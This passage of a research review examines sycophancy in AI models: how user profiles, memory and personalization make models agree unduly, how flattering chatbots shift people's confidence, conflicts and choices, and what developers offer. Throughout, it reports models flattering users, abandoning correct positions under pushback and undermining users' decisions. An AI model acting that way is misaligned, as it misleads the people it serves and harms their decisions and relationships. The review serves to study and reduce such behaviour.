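| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | no significant change |
| GPT-5.1 | 41% | no significant change | no significant change |

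GPT-5.1 became no more sycophantic with either kind of context, so the increase is not inevitable. Jain and colleagues suggest that Llama 4 Scout may not have shown the effect of profiles because it is poor at building them. Its 25-point rise with past conversations is less certain than the other figures, because the researchers discarded 38% of those contexts after the model produced gibberish.

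The researchers think the large effects of profiles may have come less from the information in them than from the prompt that supplied them, which told the model to personalize its answer. Some models also became more agreeable when given unrelated conversations that contained nothing about the user, by 5 points for GPT-4.1 Mini, 9 for Gemini and 15 for Llama.

In the two models where the researchers could check, the increase did not depend on how accurately the model captured the student's personality. This looks more like a general shift toward agreement than a response to individual taste. The researchers did not ask students how much agreement they wanted, so the study cannot show whether those who share Omar's taste also got extra flattery.

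The model's understanding of the student did matter on political topics. Students rated how closely short explanations of policy matched their own views on a four-point scale. Past conversations did not significantly change the ratings on average, but ratings were a quarter to half a point higher when the model had inferred the student's politics very accurately than when it had inferred nothing.

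### A matched profile in 14 models

Bhattacharjee and colleagues separated the effect of a profile from the effect of extra text. They wrote 3,298 messages, each for a particular invented person and meant to draw unwarranted agreement, and sent them to 14 models with different material before the message. The table shows how each kind of material changed the rate of inappropriate agreement compared with sending the message alone.

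| Material before the message | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Profile of the matching person | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with that person | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long conversation with an invented person, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Profile of a different person | little change |
| Long technical conversation only | −1.45 |

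The matched profile increased inappropriate agreement in every model, by amounts ranging from 0.3 points in Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 points in GPT-4o Mini. The average effect was almost the same for medium and high stakes. It weakened when a long conversation separated the profile from the message, either because the profile was further away or because the conversation had already supplied much of the same information.

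A model that became friendlier whenever it saw a profile would also have reacted to mismatched profiles. A matched profile may work by making the user's message more believable. For example, a plan to open a café fits a confident person who has always wanted to run one, even though their savings still cover only five months of rent.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues present the experiment as a stress test. The people are invented and their profiles are complete and relevant, while a real assistant's memory might be sparse or wrong. The researchers suggest that memory systems could summarize profiles differently or withhold them when a task calls for correction. But withholding a profile at the right moment would require the system to recognize that the user needs correcting.

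### Over-personalization and its costs

Two benchmarks treat flattery as one of several ways a model can overuse personal information. *OP-Bench* (Hu, Long and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 1,700 items, both without memory and with each of four memory systems. Every memory system lowered the overall score, by 26.2% to 61.1%. But three-quarters of the items concern irrelevant personal references or repetition, so the overall score is a weak measure of sycophancy.

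On the sycophancy items alone, GPT-4o-mini without memory scored 81 out of 100 for resisting false claims related to the user's profile, and 83 for not automatically taking the user's side in moral and social dilemmas. With memory, the scores fell to 38–44 and 43–51. More elaborate memory systems did worse overall, but on false claims the simplest one, which retrieves old passages, did about as badly as the others.

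Hu and colleagues found that the memory systems retrieved entries even for questions that had nothing to do with the user. After adjusting for length, the models gave the retrieved memories more than twice as much attention as the question. Filtering or compressing the memories helped only partly, and often made the assistant worse at using personal information when it was needed.

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, compared the effects of profiles and retrieved memories in 13 models and found that profiles generally worsened results more. Their test, PRISK, has a sycophancy score on which 100 means a reply doesn't drift toward the user's preferences at all. A profile lowered that score from 55.1 to 0.9 in Gemini 2.5 Pro, and from 99.5 to 64.6 even in GPT-5.4-mini, the most resistant model.

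The researchers also reversed the preference in a profile, for example from favoring one option to favoring its rival, and 94.8% of the replies switched sides, so the profile mostly determined the answer, rather than the merits of the options. That would be helpful for a choice between holiday destinations but dangerous for a choice between medical treatments. The score does not always distinguish these cases, because the judge compares a personalized reply with a general one and counts a shift toward the user as sycophancy. Wang and colleagues accept that some of this shift may be desirable, and found that people's ratings of usefulness did not rise and fall with it.

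They then asked models to consider, before answering, whether the personal information was necessary. In Claude Haiku 4.5, this improved the score for avoiding irrelevant references from 15.6 to 91, but the sycophancy score only from about 1 to 42.5. Keeping a model from mentioning that the user is a nurse with two children seems much easier than keeping that information from changing its verdict.

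### Adapting the manner and fixing the judgment

A common proposal is to let tone, detail and format vary between users while factual and moral judgments stay the same. Omar and Ruth would both learn that five months of savings is too little, Omar in one blunt sentence and Ruth after some kind words about her idea.

*Personalisation within bounds* (2023) introduced a broader framework of the same name, which sets limits in three tiers. Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2024) developed it further in *The Benefits, Risks and Bounds of Personalising the Alignment*. The first tier is law, which forbids some adaptations outright, such as a model that incites genocide. Companies then set their own limits within the law, and may differ on questions such as how partisan a model can become. Users control whatever remains, which might include style, reading level and what the model remembers.

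Flattery is generally legal, so this framework leaves it to companies to limit. Kirk and colleagues warn that personalization can reinforce a user's biases and that models already tend to mirror their users. They also say that a personalized model may not produce results the user would endorse on reflection, particularly if it learns from behavior instead of explicit requests. But their tiers only specify who decides, and don't resolve whether a company should let a model tell Ruth that her plan is sound.

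Under Gârbacea's more specific rule, models may freely adapt behavior that mainly affects the user, such as tone and length. Factual accuracy, safety and behavior that affects other people must stay the same for everyone. Value-laden and emotionally charged subjects fall in between and need safeguards. The café question fits all three categories because the rent is a fact, the decision is emotional, and the user would lose the most if the café failed. A rule based on harm to others gives little protection against flattery, so protection must come mainly from the accuracy requirement.

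*Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) notes that researchers have not clearly distinguished sycophancy from personalization. Three features of ordinary advice make it hard to separate manner from judgment.

- **Detail.** A user who likes short, cheerful replies may get one that leaves out the sentence about the savings. Each remaining sentence is true, but the warning has gone. In PRISK, GPT-5.4 included 87.4% of the options that would be useful to a given person when it had no profile, and 34.2% when it had that person's profile.
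- **Hedging.** "Five months may feel a little tight" and "five months is too short" express nearly the same judgment, but a hopeful reader could take the first as permission.
- **Facts about the user.** If Ruth's family will cover the rent, the advice should change. The evidence that a judgment requires can stay the same for everyone, but the verdict cannot.

*APM* (2026), an evaluation of style personalization, argues that adapting style does not directly affect the information people receive and so raises fewer concerns about filter bubbles. It also reports that conditioning on style can interact with biased behavior and recommends monitoring. The first claim holds for formality but less well for length, because a shorter answer has to leave something out.

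### Tests of the compromise

The closest test so far had mixed results. Kelley and Riedl (2026), in *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence*, compared replies from nine models with and without a description of an invented user. The descriptions covered traits such as age, education and personality, and the models received no instructions on how to use them. An AI judge decided which reply in each pair showed more of a given quality. If personalization had no effect, the personalized reply would win 50% of the time.

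| Quality | Reddit conflicts | Personal advice |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional validation | 63.8% | 65.8% |
| Hedging and deference | 68.3% | 70.0% |
| Accepting the user's framing | 50.9% | 26.8% |
| Assigning responsibility | 50.3% | – |

In the Reddit conflicts, where the forum had blamed the poster, the models became gentler without changing how they assigned responsibility, which is what the compromise calls for. With about 2,250 comparisons across the nine models, the uncertainty in the 50.3% is only about two points, so a large average shift is unlikely. In the personal advice, the models became gentler and also challenged the user's framing more often. The description gave them something to base a challenge on, but challenges based on randomly assigned personality traits are not necessarily good.

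The models did worse in debates. After a model had argued for a position and the user said "I strongly disagree", the personalized reply was more open to the user's view in 72.6% of pairs. This openness was greater for users whose descriptions suggested that they liked validation. In a test on one model, demographic details alone produced the effect, but the same amount of neutral text did not.

In longer debates between two copies of that model, knowing who the opponent was did not significantly increase how often the defender abandoned its position. The defender did so significantly more often when the opponent either argued from invented personal experience or pressed for an immediate preference that conflicted with their own long-term goal. A café owner who answers a warning with "I know this neighborhood, I grew up here" might therefore win the argument without giving any evidence about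 the rent. But growing up there may be relevant evidence, and the experiment does not separate yielding to relevant experience from yielding to irrelevant experience.

Kelley and Riedl's encouraging result for moral judgments conflicts with that of Jain and colleagues, who used the same forum and found that flattery rose sharply when models had memory profiles. Jain and colleagues instructed their models to personalize and gave them profiles from real conversations, while Kelley and Riedl used invented people and reduced each post to a neutral summary. The measures also differ. A relative comparison can miss existing flattery, because if both replies excuse the poster, the judge will record no difference in how much responsibility they assign. Kelley and Riedl also acknowledge that real users may hear a warm, hedged reply as agreement when a careful reader would not.

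Having a model work in a fixed order may help more than relying on it to keep tone and judgment apart. Isley and colleagues avoided most of the extra leniency by having Claude settle its judgment before softening its tone. They did not tailor the tone to individual users, but developers could do so by providing the user's profile only at the second step. The first step would still need the relevant facts about the user, so someone would have to separate the family's offer to pay the rent from the user's wish to hear good news.

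None of these studies runs the fuller test of varying a user's finances and taste for praise independently and having real users judge the results. In that test, the assistant's verdict on the café should change when researchers change only the user's finances, but not when they change only how much the user likes praise. Real users would read the replies and say what they thought the assistant had advised.

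The compromise also requires somebody to choose the standard behind the judgments that must be the same for every user, a choice that personalization seemed to avoid. Kirk and colleagues point out that asking which values a model should follow also means asking whose values. If developers take the standard from a reward model trained on everyone's labels, they will bring back the pooled taste for agreement, and personalization will change only the tone each user gets.

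## Letting users choose an agreeable assistant

A personalized system has to infer how much disagreement each user wants. Developers could instead ask users to choose between an assistant that supports them, one that stays neutral and one that argues. Developers would not have to infer Omar's taste from his labels or average it with Ruth's, so pooling could not distort the result, and any flattery users received would be their own choice.

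### The case for choice

Adults already decide whose advice to take. They choose sympathetic friends and newspapers that share their politics, and they don't need permission to want encouragement in decisions that mainly affect their own lives. Their needs also differ in ways a developer can't see. Someone about to sign the lease on a café needs to hear about the risks, while someone who signed last week may have more use for encouragement.

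A setting may also reflect people's considered wishes better than a preference label, which records a rater's immediate reaction to two replies. A user can choose the challenging assistant when calm, and it will still challenge them when they would rather hear praise, unless they change the setting. A setting also lets people separate what they want by default from what they want on request, as many PRISM respondents did.

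Autonomy is a weaker argument for letting users choose an agreeable assistant when the flattery harms someone else. It can harm a partner who pays half the rent or a brother the user is quarrelling with, and neither of them chose it.

### What competition can guarantee

Supporters of choice also expect competition to discipline providers, because a user who finds one assistant too flattering can switch to another. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) prove a version of this claim in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They show that, under certain conditions, competition serves users about as well as a perfectly aligned assistant would, even if every company's aims differ from the users'.

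Let u(a, y) be the value to the user of taking action a when the facts are y, and let Uᵢ(a, y) be its value to provider i, all on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem assumes that some weighted average of the providers' objectives comes close to the user's:

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε for every a and y.

The weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and c can be any constant. Collina and colleagues give the example of a doctor who consults models from several drug companies. Each company wants patients to get good treatment but also wants to sell its own drug. Because the companies compete for the same sales, these biases cancel in the average, which matches the doctor's objective.

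In the version of the theorem closest to choosing from a menu, each provider first commits to a model. The user then works out which model will give the best result on average and uses only that one. In any Nash equilibrium, where no provider could gain by changing only its own model, the user does at most 2ε worse than with a perfectly aligned provider.

The proof starts by assuming that the user ends up more than 2ε worse off than with a perfectly aligned model. Any provider could then release that model, and the user would switch to it. In equilibrium no provider gains by doing this, so each values the current outcome at least as highly as the aligned one. The weighted average of the providers' objectives is therefore also at least as high under the current outcome. But apart from the constant, that average is always within ε of the user's own objective, so the user can be at most 2ε worse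 off than with the aligned model, which contradicts the assumption.

A bias that all providers share does not cancel. Suppose every provider has the same objective as the user, except that it gains an extra 0.2 whenever the user brings a problem back to an assistant instead of to a friend. Every weighted average of the providers' objectives then contains the same 0.2. Even the best constant c leaves ε at 0.1, which weakens the guarantee by 0.2, the full size of the bias. Adding a hundred providers with the same interest would not help. Offsetting the bias would require a provider that loses when users come back. A company that charges a flat monthly fee and pays for the computing behind every reply might partly qualify, though it also needs users to renew.

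Existing assistants do lean the same way. For *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) sent 60 standard requests for advice to 102 models from 17 companies. Every model gave, on average, more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. The cause could be similar incentives or similar flaws in training. Collina and colleagues suggest that their assumption could also hold by chance, if every company aims at the user's objective and misses in a random direction, but misses in the same direction don't average out.

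In tests, Collina and colleagues created 100 imperfect judges of ethical scenarios by varying a prompt, and another 100 judges of films in the same way. The best weighted average of the judges had a squared error 52% lower than the best single judge's on the scenarios and 71% lower on the films. Different errors can therefore partly cancel, but no shared commercial incentive shaped these judges to agree with anyone.

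The theorem assumes that providers care about what the user does, but not about which provider the user picks. Real companies want customers, which should help users by giving each company a reason to offer a more honest assistant than its rivals. This works only if users can recognize honesty and want it. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants often called a flattering assistant "objective" or "fair". The theorem also assumes that users care only about actions and outcomes, but real users may pick an assistant partly because praise is pleasant.

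### Flattery in conflicts and politics

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng and colleagues tested how flattery affects people in a conflict. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person Reddit users had blamed in a dispute, then read a reply that either took their side or told them they were wrong. In a third, participants discussed a real conflict from their past with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored on seven-point scales after flattering replies than after critical ones.

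| Experiment | Participants | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, varying tone | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, varying the stated source | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote messages to the other person in the imagined disputes. About 75% of those who read a critical reply apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who read a flattering one. Even so, people in the live chat said they were 13% more likely to return to the flattering assistant.

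These figures compare the effects of an approving chatbot with those of a condemning one. An earlier version of the paper explains that, in the live chat, one chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". These instructions applied regardless of what the user had done. Some participants had presumably behaved well, and the second chatbot may have made them feel unnecessarily guilty. Without a neutral chatbot or a group that talked to nobody, the experiment can't show how much of the 1.04 points came from flattery. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral condition, and explain that people often took "neutral" replies as approval.

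Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025) studied political views in three experiments with 3,285 people, four topics and four language models, published as *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*. Participants first stated their position on a topic such as gun control and how certain they were, according to Tech Policy Press' *What Research Says About AI Sycophancy*. Talking with sycophantic chatbots made people overconfident and their views more extreme. PsyPost's *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are better than average* reports that the chatbots also raised people's opinions of themselves, and quotes the researchers' warning about AI "echo chambers".

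Conlon and Schwardmann read the same experiments more narrowly. They point out that standard models had no effect on political attitudes, and that only chatbots explicitly instructed to agree or disagree sometimes shifted them. On that reading, the experiments provide little evidence about the harm an ordinary assistant does, but they are directly relevant to letting users choose a setting, because an "agreeable" setting would be an explicit instruction to agree.

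### Three weeks with a validating assistant

People who choose an agreeable assistant may use it for months, but the longest of these experiments lasted three weeks. In it, Ibrahim and colleagues gave 1,364 people one of three assistants or none. The researchers wrote 16 conversation topics in which the user had done, or was considering, something possibly unwise, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, so unwarranted validation could do some damage.

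The table compares the validating assistant with the neutral one. The researchers had named the first four outcomes in advance as their main tests.

| Outcome | Difference in standard deviations | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|
| Inclination to seek advice from AI over friends and family | +0.19 | Yes |
| Feeling understood by other people | −0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | +0.01 | No |
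| Rating oneself above the average person | +0.06 | No |
| Satisfaction with real-life social interactions | −0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with others | −0.03 | No |

Participants enjoyed other people's company slightly less, but the other three main outcomes did not change. They saw as much of other people as before and felt no less understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that the validating assistant changed what participants compared other people to. People with the neutral assistant felt more understood by humans than by the AI, by 0.56 points on average. With the validating assistant, the gap was only 0.13 points, and in a statistical model this difference accounted for 41% of the drop in satisfaction. The researchers did not vary the gap directly, so this explanation is less certain than the drop itself.

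Unlike Rathje and colleagues, the three-week study found no effect on how participants rated themselves. The difference may be because Rathje and colleagues' chatbots discussed politics in brief conversations, and it may also matter whom participants compared themselves with. Participants in the three-week study showed a weak tendency to rate themselves above specific people in their lives, but it was not statistically significant (0.11 standard deviations, p = 0.08).

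A fifth of a standard deviation is a small effect for any one person. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that it could still add up across hundreds of millions of users, and nobody knows whether it would grow or fade after three weeks. People with the validating assistant also reported stronger intentions to act on its advice, which was more self-focused and less considerate of others than the advice from the other two assistants.

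The study assigned people to assistants instead of letting them choose from a menu. People who would choose a validating assistant might be able to enjoy the validation without taking it too seriously, or they might be the most easily influenced by it.

### Flattery in thirty economic decisions

Conlon and Schwardmann reached a more reassuring result. They gave each of 1,510 Americans ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money, how much of $3 to share with a stranger and how much tax a household owes. Participants said which way they were leaning, then either decided at once or first discussed the decision with a chatbot for about three minutes. One chatbot imitated ordinary ChatGPT, and the other had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons for it.

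The ordinary chatbot was already flattering, since 62% of the arguments it raised supported the participant's leaning. Yet it brought people with opposite leanings closer together, narrowing the gap between their choices by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the 1.03 measured without a chatbot. Of 249 researchers surveyed about the experiment, 82.3% predicted that such a chatbot would push the two sides further apart. The chatbot also reduced people's errors by 0.12 standard deviations on questions with a correct answer.

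Extra flattery removed most of this effect. The second chatbot raised supporting arguments 77% of the time, and its users' choices were about as far apart as those of people who had no advice. The gap narrowed by only 0.03 standard deviations, too little to distinguish from zero.

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect some flattery and correct for it. Suppose a participant is inclined to put most of their money into stocks. The evidence supports 50%, but the chatbot recommends 60% to please them. A participant who expects ten points of flattery subtracts ten and chooses 50%. If the chatbot recommends 75%, the same correction leaves them at 65%. Consistent with this, the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap more among people who used AI at least weekly, who probably knew better what to expect. But correction works only while the advice still depends on the evidence, so users couldn't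 correct for a chatbot that recommended 75% to every optimist.

Narrowing the gap is not always an improvement. Two people may differ about how much to give a stranger because they have different values, and the experiment doesn't show that an amount in the middle is right. Participants became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but flattery can also raise confidence.

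The experiment also tested whether people want more flattery than they already get. After each conversation, participants rated the chatbot and said whether they would like the same one again. On average, they rated the extra-flattering chatbot 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want it back, although that difference was only marginally significant. These differences are tiny, but they give companies no reason to increase flattery. A minority of participants could still have loved the extra-flattering chatbot, which the averages wouldn't show.

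Conlon and Schwardmann did not find that companies were making their models more sycophantic. The earliest of the 102 models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones, but there was no significant trend after 2024. About three-quarters of the models were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, and none was as sycophantic as the extra-flattering one.

### Why the studies disagree

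The studies disagree in large part because they compared flattery with different things. Cheng and colleagues compared it with condemnation, Ibrahim and colleagues with neutrality, and Conlon and Schwardmann with no advice. An ordinary assistant both informs and flatters, so it can be better than no advice but worse than an equally informed assistant that flatters less. When Conlon and Schwardmann compared the two chatbots with each other, the more flattering one left people closer to their initial leanings, as one would expect from the other studies.

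The choice of comparison matters even within a single topic. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues compared a validating assistant with a neutral one in discussions of conflicts. After one conversation, the validating assistant had not made participants blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. This suggests that condemnation produced part of the large effect Cheng and colleagues found. The experiment is not a direct replication, though, because blaming the other person differs from believing that you are right. And if people hear neutral replies as approval, the neutral assistant also flatters them to some degree, which would make the difference look smaller.

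Subject matter probably plays a part as well. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant difference between moral and other decisions, but their moral decisions mostly involved small sums and strangers, and nobody had to defend how they had treated a family member. Their chatbot could also provide useful information, such as how a tax schedule works or what a lottery ticket is worth. In a personal quarrel, a chatbot has only the user's account, so it can add little information of its own, and its slant may be most of what the user receives. Conlon and Schwardmann accept that flattery could do more harm in matters closer to people's identity.

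The studies also differ in whether they removed flattery or added more to an assistant that already flatters. In Ibrahim and colleagues' three-way choice, most people preferred the validating assistant to neutral or challenging ones, while Conlon and Schwardmann's participants slightly preferred the usual amount of flattery to extra flattery. Both results make sense if people like roughly the amount they are used to.

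The effect of offering users an agreeable assistant as an option depends on what they would otherwise have. If they would otherwise get no advice, an agreeable assistant seems fairly harmless in the decisions that Conlon and Schwardmann studied. But a user who switches from an ordinary assistant to a more agreeable one gives up most of the benefit of asking for advice.

### What companies offer

OpenAI introduced preset personalities in ChatGPT alongside GPT-5 in August 2025, letting users choose the assistant's manner. By that November the options included Friendly, Candid, Professional and Cynical, and users later gained controls for warmth and enthusiasm. These labels describe tone, not how readily each personality will contradict the user.

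People can become attached to a particular assistant. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and many users protested, some of them describing the loss of a friend. Within days, OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers. It retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that only 0.1% of users still chose it on a given day.

The protest came after OpenAI had rolled back GPT-4o's most flattering version and trained GPT-5 to flatter less, and some protesters may have wanted the flattery back. Others missed a familiar writing style or a model their work depended on, or resented losing it without warning. The 0.1% figure is also hard to interpret, because most users had no access to the model by then. It still amounts to 100,000 people for every 100 million users, enough to matter to a developer who cares about minority tastes.

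Anthropic has concentrated on reducing flattery for everyone. Its *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined about 38,000 conversations from March and April 2026 in which people asked Claude what they should do in their own lives. An automated classifier judged whether Claude pushed back when it should, held its position under challenge, praised ideas in proportion to their merit and spoke frankly. It found sycophancy in 9% of conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. Conversations about relationships were 12% of the total, so they accounted for about a third of the sycophantic ones.

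Users could already get agreement by arguing, without choosing an agreeable assistant. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of the conversations where people pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't. People pushed back most often in conversations about relationships, where Claude usually gets only one side of the story.

Anthropic turned these patterns of pushback into invented relationship problems, had Claude answer them, and used another copy of Claude to grade the answers for training. The next model, Claude Opus 4.7, was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6 in relationship guidance. The test was hard because the new model had to continue real conversations in which an older model had already given in. But Anthropic changed many other things between the two models and says it cannot attribute the improvement to this training. Claude models also graded the test, so it could miss any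 flattery they fail to recognize.

User satisfaction might not have revealed the problem. The Decoder's *"Daddy", "Master", "Guru"* describes another Anthropic analysis, of 1.5 million conversations, which found rare cases where Claude undermined people's ability to make their own decisions. Those people at first rated the conversations positively.

### Defaults, warnings and fixed standards

A developer could make a candid assistant the default and offer the agreeable one as an option. Researchers have not tested this with assistants that differ in flattery. In a related result, Conlon and Schwardmann's participants wanted the same chatbot again about 65% of the time, and extra flattery changed that figure by only 1.5 points. This suggests that the default would matter a great deal, since most people might stay with whichever assistant they used first. However, the participants did not know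 what the other chatbot was like, and a clearly labeled menu could lead more of them to switch.

Warning users that an assistant is agreeable has some support in theory but little evidence behind it. If people correct for the flattery they expect, a warning should help them do so. A menu would provide that warning automatically, since anyone who picks the "supportive" option knows what they asked for. In the closest test, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a reply came from an AI and others that it came from a person. People trusted the AI less, but its flattery affected their judgment just as much. However, participants were not warned that the reply would take their side. Ibrahim and colleagues call for tests of more specific warnings and of prompts that ask users to reflect.

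There is better evidence for letting users choose only an assistant's tone. In their first experiment, Cheng and colleagues varied the tone of the replies separately from the verdict. A warm, casual reply changed people's views of the conflict no more than a machine-like one with the same verdict. Letting Jan have a gentle assistant and Omar a blunt one should therefore do little harm if both get the same judgment about the café. The researchers conclude that changing an assistant's tone won't remove the effects of flattery. But they fixed the verdicts in advance, which a live assistant can't do, and models trained for warmth tend to agree more.

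A fixed honesty standard would go further and apply to every option users can choose. Developers have shown that training can reduce measured flattery, as Anthropic did with Opus 4.7 and OpenAI with GPT-5. They have not published experiments on whether users of the more candid models make better decisions or maintain friendships longer.

A company that adopts such a standard alone risks losing customers to one that doesn't. The risk depends on the rival, because people liked flattery much better than condemnation but liked extra flattery no better than the ordinary amount. Cheng and colleagues doubt that the market will solve the problem and suggest that regulators could require companies to test models for sycophancy before release. Requiring this of all providers would address the shared bias that competition can't remove, but officials would have to decide how much agreement is too much.

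Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that offering a choice of styles will be enough, because most of their participants chose validation even after trying the alternatives. This shows what people would choose from a menu, but not whether having one leaves them worse off. To find out, researchers could give one group a candid assistant and another a menu, and follow both for several weeks. If 54.6% of the second group chose validation and lost 0.20 standard deviations of social satisfaction, the average difference between the groups would be about 0.11 standard deviations. Detecting it reliably would take roughly 1,300 people in each group, nearly as many as in the whole three-week study.
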